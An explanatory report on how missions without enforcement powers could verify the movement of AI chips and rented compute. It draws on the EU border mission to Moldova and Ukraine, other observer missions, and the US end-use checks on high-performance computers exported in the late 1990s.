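# Verifying cross-border movement of AI chips and compute without enforcement powers

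## What is to be verified, and what a mission without enforcement powers may do

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. Data centres install them in servers by the thousand, and the best-known designer is the US company NVIDIA. The United States restricts sales of the most capable chips to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses the exports and enforces the rules. Restricted buyers still obtain some chips. *Chip smuggling*, a tally of allegations by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the total at almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly the computing capacity of that many NVIDIA H100 chips.

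Diversion occurs when a chip ends up in a place, with a user or in a use other than the one declared or authorised. Verification means gathering information good enough to judge whether diversion has happened, or more generally whether somebody has kept to a declaration or a rule. Enforcement means stopping or punishing a breach. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) make the same distinction in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, where the methods they survey for US export controls detect violations that investigators must then follow up. A body with no power to search, seize or arrest can therefore verify, at least in principle, though how well it can do so depends on what it has access to.

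### The route of one server

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders a server with eight AI chips. NVIDIA designs the chips, a contract manufacturer fabricates them, and another contractor may package and test them. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo then installs them in the server. Some customers buy directly from NVIDIA or the builder. Others buy from a reseller, which gets its stock from a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but there are many resellers below them, mostly small and spread around the world.

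A freight forwarder, the firm that books the transport and often files the customs papers, then ships the server, perhaps through a warehouse in a third country. Customs officers clear it out of one country and into another. Staff at the data centre unpack it, log it and bolt it into a rack. Everyone who holds the server leaves some record, but it can go missing at any handover.

| Holder | Record | Who keeps the record | How custody can be lost |
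|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, server builder | Serial numbers, purchase order, invoice, buyer's end-use statement, export licence if the sale needs one | The seller; BIS for the licence | The buyer is a front company |
| Distributor, reseller | Resale invoices, customer checks | Each firm, often in a different country | Resale to someone the first seller never checked |
| Forwarder, carrier | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | The transport firms, the sender and the named recipient | Delivery elsewhere, or re-export (shipment onward to a third country) |
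| Customs | Export filing, import declaration | The governments concerned | False description of the goods |
| Warehouse | Receiving report, inventory log | The warehouse operator | Removal or substitution before installation |
| Data centre | Intake record, rack inventory | The operator | Removal after a check, or rental to an undeclared user |

Outsiders cannot get access to much of this paperwork. For goods leaving the United States, the exporter or its forwarder must file the shipment's details electronically beforehand. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read the filings, but the government does not publish them, for commercial and national-security reasons. A server assembled in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia requires no US export filing, so the only records are customs entries in Taiwan and Malaysia. The first buyer's address is also a poor guide to where the chips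 go. NVIDIA estimates in *Segment Information* that 76% of its fiscal year 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came ultimately from end customers in the United States and Europe.

Legal responsibility also weakens at the first resale. NVIDIA and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. Under US guidance, a seller who sees a red flag in the deal, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, must ask questions and may not "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. But a seller who asked and got a plausible reply has little legal reason to track the server through later owners.

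BIS's own files have a different gap. Licence applications and export filings show what has gone to a buyer over time, but not what is on site today, and the agency's general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log. BIS did require such logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres in its Validated End User scheme. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it abolished that authorisation in November 2026.

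Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip. They propose that auditors draw a random sample of chips and trace its paperwork from the manufacturer to the final facility. They expect these audits mainly to show whether US companies and their foreign subsidiaries sell directly to prohibited customers. They think the method is useful on its own only against opponents of low to moderate skill, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They also suggest a chip register, a central list of chips by serial number and owner, from which auditors could draw their sample. A register that covered re-exports would need help from re-exporters and foreign governments, some of which may not cooperate.

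### Location, user and use

If an inspector reaches the Malaysian data centre and finds all eight chips in the rack with their serial numbers intact, that is good evidence of where the chips were on the day of the visit. It does not show who controls them, since the operator may be a front for somebody else, or what programs the chips ran the night before.

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish end location, end user and end use because each requires different evidence. Shipping papers, visits, video inspections and timed signals from the chips provide evidence of location. To check the user, a verifier uses company registers, ownership records and government lists of restricted parties. These work well for screening buyers before a sale but cannot serve as continuous monitoring, because a buyer that passes the check can change owners within months.

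The purpose of a computation is the hardest thing to establish. A verifier can compare the declared purpose with the customer's line of business, and a biology laboratory that suddenly used vast amounts of computing power would stand out, but a well-funded buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business fits. An operator can calculate how much computation a customer has used by multiplying the peak speed of a chip, the share of that speed actually reached, the seconds of use and the number of chips. For example, a thousand chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 30 days, perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The total would show whether a customer had exceeded a cap on quantity, but not whether the customer had run a chatbot or a weapons simulation. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, including work on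 weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

A chip's location is the weakest guide to who is using it when its computing power is rented out. In remote access, a customer in one country sends a program and data over a network to chips in another, which run the program and send back the results. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as typically renting capacity in another company's data centre, without receiving the underlying hardware, software or technology. Because no chip moves, customs officers have nothing to inspect, and a check on the chips' location would find nothing wrong.

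This grew into a substantial trade. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could lawfully rent time on them in neighbouring countries. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 it issued a rule requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that serve companies headquartered in China on a large scale. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop circumvention through third countries.

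Evidence about rented computing power is in the data-centre operator's contracts, customer records and usage logs, not at the border. A mission without enforcement powers can examine these records only if someone agrees to open them.

### Powers, consent and the reach of export law

Executive powers are legal authority to stop, search, seize, arrest or compel the production of documents on a state's territory. Normally only that state's own police, customs officers and courts hold them. A foreign or international body has them only if the host state, the country where the chips, warehouses or data centres are, grants them. Without that grant, the body may observe, advise and inspect by consent.

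The European Union has separate legal forms for the two situations, which the Council of the EU's *EU agencies' mandate on the external dimension of asylum and migration* (2025) summarises. Frontex, the EU's border agency, can conclude a working arrangement with a country outside the Union, which is a non-binding framework for "non-executive operational cooperation". This covers the exchange of information, training and advice. Frontex needs a status agreement to send teams that carry out border checks and surveillance themselves. The European Commission negotiates that agreement, with authorisation from the Council, where the member states sit, and the consent of the European Parliament.

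The stronger form, a status agreement, takes much longer. According to the Council of the EU's *European Union Support to Ukraine's Border Management Authorities* (2025), it is an international treaty that must settle the deployed staff's civil and criminal liability, their tasks and powers, and respect for fundamental rights. The process has historically taken one to two years from the Commission's first recommendation to entry into force, and the host must then request a deployment and negotiate an operational plan with Frontex. Ukraine has had only a working arrangement, signed in 2007. Under it, Ukraine has received webinars and a weapons-detection course for dog handlers and has taken part in joint action days against trafficking, but the arrangement gives no basis for a Frontex operation on Ukrainian soil. In October 2024 Ukraine's president set up a team to negotiate a status agreement.

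By late 2025 the EU had status agreements with Moldova and five countries in the Western Balkans. Working arrangements, which provide a weaker mandate, extended as far as Canada, Nigeria and the United States. If states treated the verification of AI chips the same way, a mission in Southeast Asia or the Gulf would probably have to begin under a working arrangement.

At a cargo terminal, an officer with executive powers who doubts a crate labelled as office computers can open it and hold it. An observer without those powers can copy down the waybill number, ask the host's customs officers to open the crate, and report any refusal. A refusal is worth recording, but it is ambiguous evidence, because the officers may be hiding something or may only be short of staff.

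US export law complicates matters because the United States claims authority over goods long after they have left the country. US agencies say that "the law follows the goods", so a reseller in Singapore or Dubai who passes restricted chips to a forbidden buyer breaks US law even if he has never been to the United States. The claim can extend to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre abroad may need new authorisation under the November 2026 rule if it starts to supply restricted customers with chips that it imported for others.

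The United States may declare conduct abroad unlawful and attach consequences to it at home, but international law does not let it send officers to search or arrest people in another country without that country's permission. BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority. To bring a person to trial, the Justice Department must obtain an indictment and, if the suspect is abroad, usually extradition. Avellar and Grunewald note that US officials may in practice need the other government's formal cooperation to trace chips through a foreign company's records or into its buildings.

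The United States has no police powers abroad, but it has leverage over supply. BIS can refuse a company's next licence or add the company to its Entity List, which imposes special licence requirements on sales to it. A data centre that turns away an American inspector may get no more chips, even if it has broken no local law. Consent given under that pressure is still consent, and it may give American inspectors access to sites that would refuse an international mission with nothing to withhold.

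### Who could do the work

A border assistance mission places foreign customs and police advisers beside the host country's officers, as the EU did on the border between Moldova and Ukraine from 2005 to 2025. At an airport that handles servers, such advisers could help pick out suspicious consignments and watch the inspections, but they would have little chance of learning anything about rented computing power.

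Export control officers are national officials whom BIS posts abroad to carry out end-use checks. These are visits, before or after shipment, to confirm that the location, holder and use of goods match what was declared. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts, in cities including Beijing, Singapore, Dubai and Istanbul. That count appears to be out of date, since Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number at 25, with a budget request to raise it above 65. Even 25 is a small number for a corps that must cover every kind of controlled export in every region.

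The shortage of officials is the main argument for using private auditors. Under a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald favour, BIS would accredit independent firms to examine exporters' records and inspect data centres, and could make such checks a condition of export. No such accreditation exists yet. The auditors would have no right to force entry, but customers who wanted the chips would have agreed in advance to let them in.

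The manufacturer knows the serial numbers and its first buyers, and its recent chips can perform attestation, a cryptographic proof of identity made with a key stored in the device. It could therefore check a chip's identity without sending staff to the building, but only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. This method can't check chips during the weeks they spend in transit and storage. The manufacturer also has a conflict of interest, because it earns revenue from the sales it would be checking.

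Treaty inspectors would have the strongest legal basis, since states would have accepted their visits in a binding agreement. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks declared nuclear material. No such treaty covers AI chips, and Avellar and Grunewald treat international agreements on AI as a future use for methods that can first be tried in export control.

As of late 2026, the public record shows no international mission tasked with verifying the movement of AI chips. Evidence on what one could achieve has to come from missions that dealt with other goods and from national export control, and neither is a perfect stand-in. Border missions also lacked enforcement powers, but they dealt with cargo that has to cross a frontier physically. US export control officers deal with the relevant goods, but they represent a government that can cut off the next shipment,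 so their success in gaining access probably overstates what a mission without that leverage could expect.

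## The record of border missions that could only observe and advise

The fullest record of such a mission is that of the European Union Border Assistance Mission to Moldova and Ukraine (EUBAM), which worked on the two countries' border from 30 November 2005 to 30 November 2025 and had no power to stop, search or arrest. Much of its work concerned Transnistria, a strip of Moldova along the Ukrainian border that declared independence in 1990 and has governed itself since a short war in 1992. No UN member state recognises it.

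The Moldova-Ukraine border is 1,222 km long, and Moldova had no officers on the roughly 450 km that Transnistria controlled. A container could land at the Ukrainian port of Odesa, cross lawfully into Transnistria and leave by a back road without the Moldovan government knowing. Chip exporters have a similar problem when they lawfully deliver chips to a place they cannot enter and the chips are then moved elsewhere.

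### The mandate

The presidents of Moldova and Ukraine asked the EU for help in June 2005. The two governments and the European Commission signed a memorandum of understanding on 7 October, and the mission opened on 30 November. The process took six months, whereas a Frontex status agreement usually takes one to two years. It was probably faster in large part because neither host had to hand over any authority.

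According to *EU security practices in Eastern Europe* (Dobrescu, 2015), the memorandum gave the staff no authority to enforce Moldovan or Ukrainian law. Their role was to help both countries build effective border control and cooperate better with each other, and to contribute to a settlement of the Transnistrian conflict by reducing smuggling and other security threats. The memorandum also set the staff's privileges and immunities and the length of the mission (Sławiński, 2025, *Миссия Европейского Союза по оказанию приграничной помощи Республике Молдова и Украине (EUBAM)*).

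EUBAM's *Working together for regional security and economic development on the Moldovan-Ukrainian border* (2012) lists what the staff could do on the ground:

- watch customs clearance and border guard checks;
- examine border documents and records, including computerised data;
- help to prevent the smuggling of people and goods;
- ask for the re-examination of any consignment that officers had already processed;
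- visit any location on the border unannounced, including customs posts, inland police stations, revenue accounting offices and transit routes.

The strongest of these was the right to request a second inspection. An adviser who thought a lorry had passed too easily could make a formal request to the customs service, which still carried out the inspection itself.

The mission's access was limited in two important ways. Apart from the transit routes, the sites on the list were government premises, so the right to make unannounced visits did not clearly extend to a trader's warehouse. The EU teams also would not operate on Transnistrian territory, the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported when the parties signed the memorandum. The mission could see what entered Transnistria from Ukraine and what came out through official crossings, but had to infer the rest.

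### Staff and unannounced visits

Outsiders doubted early on that the mission was large enough. Jamestown Foundation's *EU Launches Unprecedented Mission on Ukraine-Moldova Border* called its visiting powers sweeping but its resources meagre, with a planned €7 million for two years, 15 core employees and 50 officers on loan from member states. The budget for those two years eventually exceeded €20 million. According to EUBAM's *Annual Report* (2007), the mission started with 69 EU experts and about 40 local staff, and the number of experts passed 100 within its first year.

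Even a hundred experts were too few to watch the whole border, which had 67 official crossing points, 25 of them on the Transnistrian stretch. Keeping one person at one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so if they had done nothing else, they could have watched about 25 posts and none of the land between them. In practice, most of them also trained officers and wrote reports.

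EUBAM used unannounced visits to make up for this shortage. An officer who cannot predict when an observer will arrive has some reason to follow procedure even on days when none comes. On these visits, EUBAM's field teams found "privileged vehicles" passing without police control through the posts on the internal boundary between Transnistria and the rest of Moldova, and laws applied loosely to people whom officials knew. But such visits deter misconduct only if somebody acts on the observers' reports, and EUBAM recorded that both countries kept their officers on 24-hour shifts after it had advised them to stop.

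### Estimating smuggling from consumption

The mission's best-known analysis concerned frozen chicken. In an April 2006 interview in RFE/RL's *Transdniester*, the mission's deputy head, Antti Hartikainen, said that almost 40,000 tonnes of chicken had gone through Odesa to Transnistria since the previous November. That came to 67 kg per inhabitant, whereas he put average consumption in Europe at a little over 10 kg a year.

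The method compares what enters a territory with what its people could plausibly use:

surplus = recorded imports − (population × consumption per head × length of the period)

Hartikainen's two figures imply a population of about 600,000, and November to early April is about five months. His figure for Europe may be too low, so others are worth trying.

| Assumed consumption per person per year | Eaten in five months | Left unexplained |
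|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 2,500 tonnes | 37,500 tonnes |
| 30 kg | 7,500 tonnes | 32,500 tonnes |
| 60 kg | 15,000 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes |

Transnistrians would have had to eat about 160 kg each a year, or nearly half a kilogram a day, to consume all of it. No reasonable correction to the consumption figure removes the surplus. The estimate could be made without entering Transnistria, from a rough population count and Ukrainian records of the shipments, which the mission was entitled to examine.

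The sum does not show where the chicken went or who moved it. Some of it might have been in cold storage or have left lawfully, so Hartikainen said only that the mission suspected that at least part of the meat was smuggled back into Ukraine and Moldova. Local authorities had caught people smuggling chicken, which supported his suspicion. *Ukraine Battles Smugglers as Europe Keeps Close Eye* (2006), a press report reposted by EU-Digest, also described how traders reloaded the chicken into smaller trucks, often with makeshift refrigeration, and drove it back into Ukraine. It sold there below the market price because it had escaped customs duties and Ukrainian sanitary inspections, and the profit was nearly $1,000 a ton.

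EUBAM also estimated that, from October 2005 to May 2006, the trade may have cost Ukraine up to €43 million and put up to €18 million of Moldovan revenue at risk. These estimates show why both governments had an interest in the result. A mission without powers needs its hosts to have such an interest if anyone is to follow up its findings.

The estimate also seems to have helped the mission. According to IPN's *EU Assistance at Moldovan-Ukrainian border reduces smuggling on Transnistrian segment*, the head of mission, Ferenc Banfi, told Moldova's prime minister that Transnistria was importing more than its population could consume, and the prime minister backed a larger mission. In May 2006 EUBAM's advisory board, which included both hosts, supported more staff, a new analysis unit and two more field offices. One office covered the port of Odesa, where the chicken had landed, and the other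 the internal boundary.

The trade continued after it was discovered. In an interview with RFE/RL around 2009, Banfi said that smuggling had greatly declined since 2005, but he still named chicken among the most smuggled goods.

### Risk analysis and shared customs data

Customs services cannot open every lorry, so they must choose which to check. Risk analysis bases that choice on evidence such as past seizures, the route, the trader's history or a suspicious declared value. EUBAM placed a risk analysis adviser in the central office of each of its four host services, the customs and border guards of both countries. It credited its advice on selective checks with a large seizure of contraband cigarettes in Odesa port, the detection of an undervalued consignment in Moldova and the interception of a shipment of hunting weapons. These were isolated successes, and EUBAM acknowledged that selective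 checking was still far from normal practice.

Later, the mission and the host services wrote a joint assessment of the border every month. Tesoriere (2016), in *Speech by Andrew Tesoriere, Head of Mission*, said that the partners used it to plan operations, including one with seven Moldovan and Ukrainian agencies from May to October 2015. It was the thirteenth joint operation under the mission and the first that the hosts planned and coordinated themselves. A weakness of writing the assessments jointly was that much of the material came from the hosts' own seizure records. A corrupt or idle customs post makes few seizures, so its records can look like those of a post with little smuggling.

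The exchange of customs data did more to fill the gap in Transnistria. In November 2006 the two customs services signed a protocol under which each would receive the other's data on goods and vehicles before they arrived, as officers typed the entries into their own systems. The procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. A trader declares a consignment to Ukrainian customs.
2. The entry goes to Moldovan customs while the goods are still on the road.
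3. Moldovan officers compare it with what the trader later declares to them, or notice that nobody has declared anything.

Step 3 let Chisinau observe goods entering Transnistria across a border where it had no staff. Tesoriere called this a "virtual presence". Ukraine and Belarus copied the system in October 2015. Moldova and Ukraine also agreed to exchange border-crossing data automatically, which the mission had long advocated, according to EUBAM's *Moldova, Ukraine, EU make it easier to move across the Moldova-Ukraine border*.

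EUBAM regarded the 2006 protocol as a first step because it left out operational information, which helps investigators pursue a case. Sharing declarations also doesn't expose a trader who lies to the first customs service, because the second receives the same false declaration and the two records agree.

At Otaci, a crossing point in northern Moldova, officers inspected a lorry leaving the country with goods in transit from Germany and the Czech Republic to Ukraine. Its papers listed mobile telephones, but the officers found fixed-line telephones worth far less. EUBAM suspected a fraud in which traders reclaim value-added tax on valuable goods that are declared but mostly do not exist. Comparing declarations would not have revealed the discrepancy. Someone had to open the boxes and be able to tell the two kinds of telephone apart.

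### What happened after a violation

An adviser who saw something wrong could tell the officer in charge, ask for a re-examination and report it to headquarters, and serious cases could go to the advisory board. Any further action was up to Moldova or Ukraine. EUBAM found that the Ukrainian authorities opened only a few criminal cases for smuggling along the entire border between July and September 2006, and that Moldova was similarly reluctant to do so. This was partly because the legal threshold for a criminal case was high. EUBAM recommended lowering it, but added that this would achieve little unless the authorities were also more willing to prosecute.

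Monitoring had more effect where the host governments had already decided to act. In December 2005 the prime ministers of Moldova and Ukraine agreed that goods leaving Transnistria for Ukraine would need clearance from Moldovan customs, and the rule took effect in March 2006. Transnistria's authorities responded by halting exports and blocking road and rail transit, and critics accused the two governments of an economic blockade. EUBAM watched the crossing points, collected figures on how many Transnistrian companies registered in Chisinau, and reported that the two governments were applying the rule fairly, but it had no part in enforcement. Hartikainen thought the mission's presence was a large part of why the governments started applying the rule at all.

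The mission did similar work after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It raised the number of experts at key points on the Transnistrian stretch of the border from 17 to 32 to watch the tighter Ukrainian controls, and Tesoriere reported that border officers had respected the rights of Russian travellers. He considered such reporting invaluable when the parties made opposing claims, such as those about lorries bringing Russian humanitarian supplies into Transnistria. A body without enforcement powers can clear a party of an accusation as well as support one, and here the mission's impartiality was more useful than a power of arrest would have been.

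The mission's negative findings need more careful interpretation. Suspected arms trafficking was among the reasons for the mission, but after a year EUBAM wrote that it could neither confirm significant trafficking in weapons nor rule it out. Jamestown Foundation's *European Union Deploys First Border Monitoring Mission* had suggested at the outset that sensationalist press reports might have exaggerated the traffic in arms, drugs and people, and that the real issue was ordinary commercial contraband. The mission's experience is consistent with that view, but also with a small weapons trade that a hundred observers missed. Hartikainen said that he knew about weapons cases from local counterparts, and in the winter his own teams had seen footprints and tyre tracks in the snow between crossing points, which showed that somebody had crossed but not what they were carrying.

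### Disagreement about the mission's effect

Nobody knows how much smuggling EUBAM prevented. Its heads tended to cite seizures, which fall when smuggling falls but also when officers stop looking. Tesoriere reported that the quantity of smuggled cigarettes detected at the border dropped sevenfold in 2015, while detected ethanol smuggling grew by half. The war in eastern Ukraine had also reduced ordinary trade and travel across the border. The figures could reflect better control of cigarettes, a switch by smugglers to another product, or less traffic. EUBAM had warned in its first year that criminal groups changed goods quickly as the risks changed.

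Tesoriere made a stronger claim about lawful cigarette shipments through Ukraine to Transnistria, saying they had fallen to zero through the combined efforts of the mission and Ukraine's fiscal service. The shipments were recorded, and the explanation is plausible. But in May 2015 Ukraine's government also passed a resolution restricting the routes for alcohol and tobacco, which only a host government could do, so it is hard to tell how much the mission contributed to the decline.

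Scholars have judged the mission by different standards. *EU Border Assistance Mission*, a peer-reviewed article from its early years, described a hectic and improvised launch, after which people came to regard the mission as a success story and a showcase for the EU. Dobrescu accepts that it is generally seen as one of the EU's most successful projects in the region, but argues that it inadvertently came to support the status quo in the Transnistria conflict, which it was supposed to help resolve. She blames contradictory EU policies more than the mission's own work. Sławiński, who studied the years 2022 to 2024, found the mission effective in its advisory and technical tasks but limited in its political ones.

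These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Dobrescu's is about peace and the others are mostly about border management. None of them measures diversion. An October 2012 evaluation, which the civil liberties group Statewatch made public, recommended that EUBAM become more involved in negotiating and monitoring free trade agreements, which suggests its work had moved far from watching lorries.

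The mandate always had an end date. The parties had extended it three times by late 2012 (Burkholder, *Activity Report*, 2012). In 2015 Brussels told the mission to design an exit strategy, and Tesoriere thought the next two years might be its last, but it lasted another ten. In December 2024 the Government of Moldova still expected an extension to November 2028 (*The mandate of the European Union Border Assistance Mission*, 2024), but the mission closed a year later. EUBAM's *20 Years for Security & Development* (2025) attributes the closure to both countries' progress as candidates for EU membership. This is the mission's own account, and it does not explain why the expectation changed within a year.

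### Yemen, Russia and Georgia

Three other missions had narrower access, and each depended on somebody else in a different way.

The UN Verification and Inspection Mechanism for Yemen began work in Djibouti in 2016. Yemen's government had asked for it so that food, fuel and other commercial goods could reach Red Sea ports outside its control without breaching the UN arms embargo. Shipping companies submitted cargo documents, and UN staff checked them, inspected the ship if they had doubts, and issued a clearance. The staff could not force captains to apply, but warships of the Saudi-led coalition effectively did, because they were likely to turn back ships without clearance. The coalition sometimes held up cleared ships too. The UN experts who monitor the embargo traced weapons to small sailing vessels called dhows and to overland routes, which inspections of declared cargo on the main shipping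 route did not cover.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent observers to two Russian checkpoints, Gukovo and Donetsk, in July 2014 at Russia's invitation. The checkpoints were on a stretch of about 400 km where Ukraine had lost control of its side of the border. About twenty observers counted people and vehicles and noted who wore military-style clothing. They could not search lorries or leave the checkpoints to look at the rest of the border, so a column of tanks could have crossed unseen a few kilometres away. Western governments cited the reports in diplomatic meetings and asked for wider access, which Russia refused. The OSCE works by consensus, so the mission ended on 30 September 2021 after Russia declined to extend its mandate.

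The EU has had a monitoring mission of about 200 unarmed observers in Georgia since October 2008, after the war between Russia and Georgia. Its mandate covers the whole country, but the authorities in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the two breakaway regions that Russia supports, do not let the monitors in, so they cannot see what a lorry unloads ten kilometres past the boundary. The monitors patrol up to the boundary lines, report new fences and closed crossings, and run a telephone hotline that both sides use to settle incidents such as the detention of a farmer who has strayed across.

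The Georgian case also shows that a mission's survival can depend on who must agree to renew it. Russia blocked an extension of the OSCE's mission in Georgia at the end of 2008 and vetoed an extension of the UN observer mission in Abkhazia in June 2009. The EU mission survived because it needed the consent of only Georgia and the EU's members. However, because the mission did not depend on Russia's agreement, Russia had no obligation to open the breakaway regions to it.

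### From frozen chicken to servers

The first difficulty in applying this record to AI chips is size. At nearly $1,000 a ton, the profit on 40,000 tonnes of chicken was at most about $40 million, and moving that much meat takes some 2,000 lorry-loads of 20 tonnes each. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg. If each server sells for $300,000, $40 million buys about 133 of them, which together weigh about 17 tonnes. An observer at a crossing point has a fair chance of noticing that many refrigerated lorries over six months, but almost no chance of noticing a few crates of servers, which may also leave by air from a city with no land border nearby.

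Consumption analysis can be adapted to chips. Demand for computing has no natural ceiling, as demand for chicken does, but a building's power supply limits the number of chips it can run. A data centre with 10 megawatts available could power at most about 1,000 eight-chip servers at roughly 10 kilowatts each, or 8,000 chips, and fewer once cooling is included. If records show 20,000 chips going to that address, at least 12,000 need another explanation. The method's weakness is that the operator can plausibly say the extra chips are in storage for a second hall that opens next year, and a mission would have to visit the warehouse to find out. Present-day analysis of the chip trade has the same problem and must also rely on coarser data.

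Chips are also easier to trace than poultry. Once somebody had reloaded the chicken into a smaller truck, nothing connected it to the original shipment. Servers have serial numbers, so an inspector who finds a server in the wrong country can in principle trace it to the first buyer. Customs services would have to include those numbers in the data they exchange. If an exchange like the one between Moldova and Ukraine recorded only "computer equipment, 40 boxes", the data would not show whether that description was true.

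The mandate would need to change too. EUBAM had the right to visit customs posts and police stations, which the government could order to admit its staff. Chips are kept mostly in private buildings, so a government such as Malaysia's could invite a mission, but a data centre owner who had not agreed to inspections could still refuse it entry. The invitation would have to include a duty on importers to admit inspectors, written into local law or the contract of sale.

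Mandate renewal is a bigger problem for chips than it was for chicken, which is eaten within months. A server can be moved at any time during the several years in which it remains valuable. A mission with a one- or two-year mandate can confirm the server's initial location but may have ended by the time the server moves. No one stayed at Gukovo to continue the count after the OSCE observers left. If the host and the exporting country each kept a copy of the chip register, a later mission or the exporting country's officials could at least resume from the last confirmed location.

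## The record of end-use inspections abroad

US officials have inspected exported technology in other countries for decades without the power to force entry. An end-use check can be a pre-licence check, which takes place before BIS approves a sale and tests whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods, or a post-shipment verification, which takes place after delivery. BIS officers stationed abroad, agents who fly in from the United States and commercial diplomats at embassies carry out the checks. BIS agents can arrest people, execute warrants and seize goods in the United States. But they may not conduct an investigation during a check abroad, according to *Export Controls* (2004), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

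### How a check works

1. BIS chooses a shipment. Its staff consider the destination, the item, the declared use and the companies involved. They favour "choke-point" technologies, which would most help a country to develop advanced weapons.
2. BIS asks for access. In some countries it can go straight to the company. In others, including China, it must apply to the government, which schedules the visit.
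3. The company sends documents in advance. For a data centre, Avellar and Grunewald would ask for the export licence, the end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors.
4. The inspectors visit. They confirm who their guides are, look at the goods and ask what the company does with them. They should also test that the servers work and look for tampered labels, because smugglers have shown inspectors replicas.
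5. The inspectors compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the seller's records and the data centre's inventory. Since a forger can put one chip's number on another, a stronger but slower test is to switch the chip on and ask for its cryptographic proof of identity.
6. The inspectors write a report and rate the check. "Favourable" means that the goods were at the right place and their use matched the licence, and "unfavourable" means that the actual use differed from the declared one. A check is "limited" if the inspectors could account for only part of the shipment and "inconclusive" if they could not finish.
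7. BIS decides what to do next. It can look harder at the company's future applications, put the company on a public list or open an investigation.

Step 5 depends on a current inventory, which BIS does not have in its files. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a visit can still be useful without an inventory if the building plainly could not hold the number of chips sent there.

### The high-performance computers of 1998

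The closest precedent for AI chips is a law on what were then called high-performance computers. In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most sales of these machines to civilian buyers and left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. In 1997 several reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. That November, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a set speed that American companies exported to any of about 50 countries of concern.

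GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covers the first year of these visits.

| Country | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China's terms account for 187 of the 286 missing checks. Another 90 or so were pending or planned for the following year, and the remaining few involved cancelled sales, exempt machines or an open investigation. Outside China, the department checked only 103 of 199 computers in a year, even though the host government was not the main obstacle there. It usually sent teams of two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries and also had to do pre-licence checks and explain US rules to local businesses.

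The agents' checklist is still a good one. They had to record the serial number, whether anyone had upgraded the machine, and whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. They also had to ask who had remote access to the computer and for what purpose, but they had little means of testing the operator's answer. Harold Johnson of GAO told a Senate committee that such visits helped to detect and deter physical diversion but did not verify use (Johnson 2000).

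US regulators could also impose stricter checks. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a congressional inquiry into China's acquisition of American technology, reports that the department could attach up to 36 safeguards to a computer's export. These included daily inspections of usage logs, which the user had to keep for at least a year, and quarterly audits by an independent consultant. Both would produce evidence about use that an agent could not get in an afternoon visit, and both resemble the audits that Avellar and Grunewald now propose for rented computing power.

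The Commerce Department told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but this count left out a check that the department had not yet closed. That check had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of US rules.

The department complained that the visits took agents away from investigations. It predicted that it would soon be impossible to check every machine as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had no analysis to show when this would happen and could not name any other check it had dropped. But the prediction looks right for AI chips. The chips that Epoch AI believes smugglers had diverted by the end of 2025 would fill roughly 37,000 eight-chip servers, compared with 390 computers in the first year of the 1997 law.

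The law also became outdated quickly. In July 1999 the government raised the speeds at which exporters needed a licence, but the law still required visits starting at the old speed. The department therefore had to keep visiting machines that many buyers could soon obtain without a licence. A rule requiring visits to every AI chip above a fixed performance level would probably have the same problem within a few years.

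### What China agreed to

The United States had asked China to allow post-shipment visits since the early 1980s, and China had refused, citing national sovereignty. The House Select Committee observed that refusing had done China little harm, because the United States kept approving a growing number of computer exports.

In June 1998 the Commerce Department and China's foreign trade ministry signed a legally nonbinding memorandum that allowed visits on certain conditions. It did not cover the 105 computers that had reached China earlier in the first year of the US law, and China allowed visits only for computers with an end-user certificate it had issued. The Commerce Department did not publish a rule requiring exporters to get the certificate until January 1999, so another 82 computers arrived without one and could not be visited under the memorandum either.

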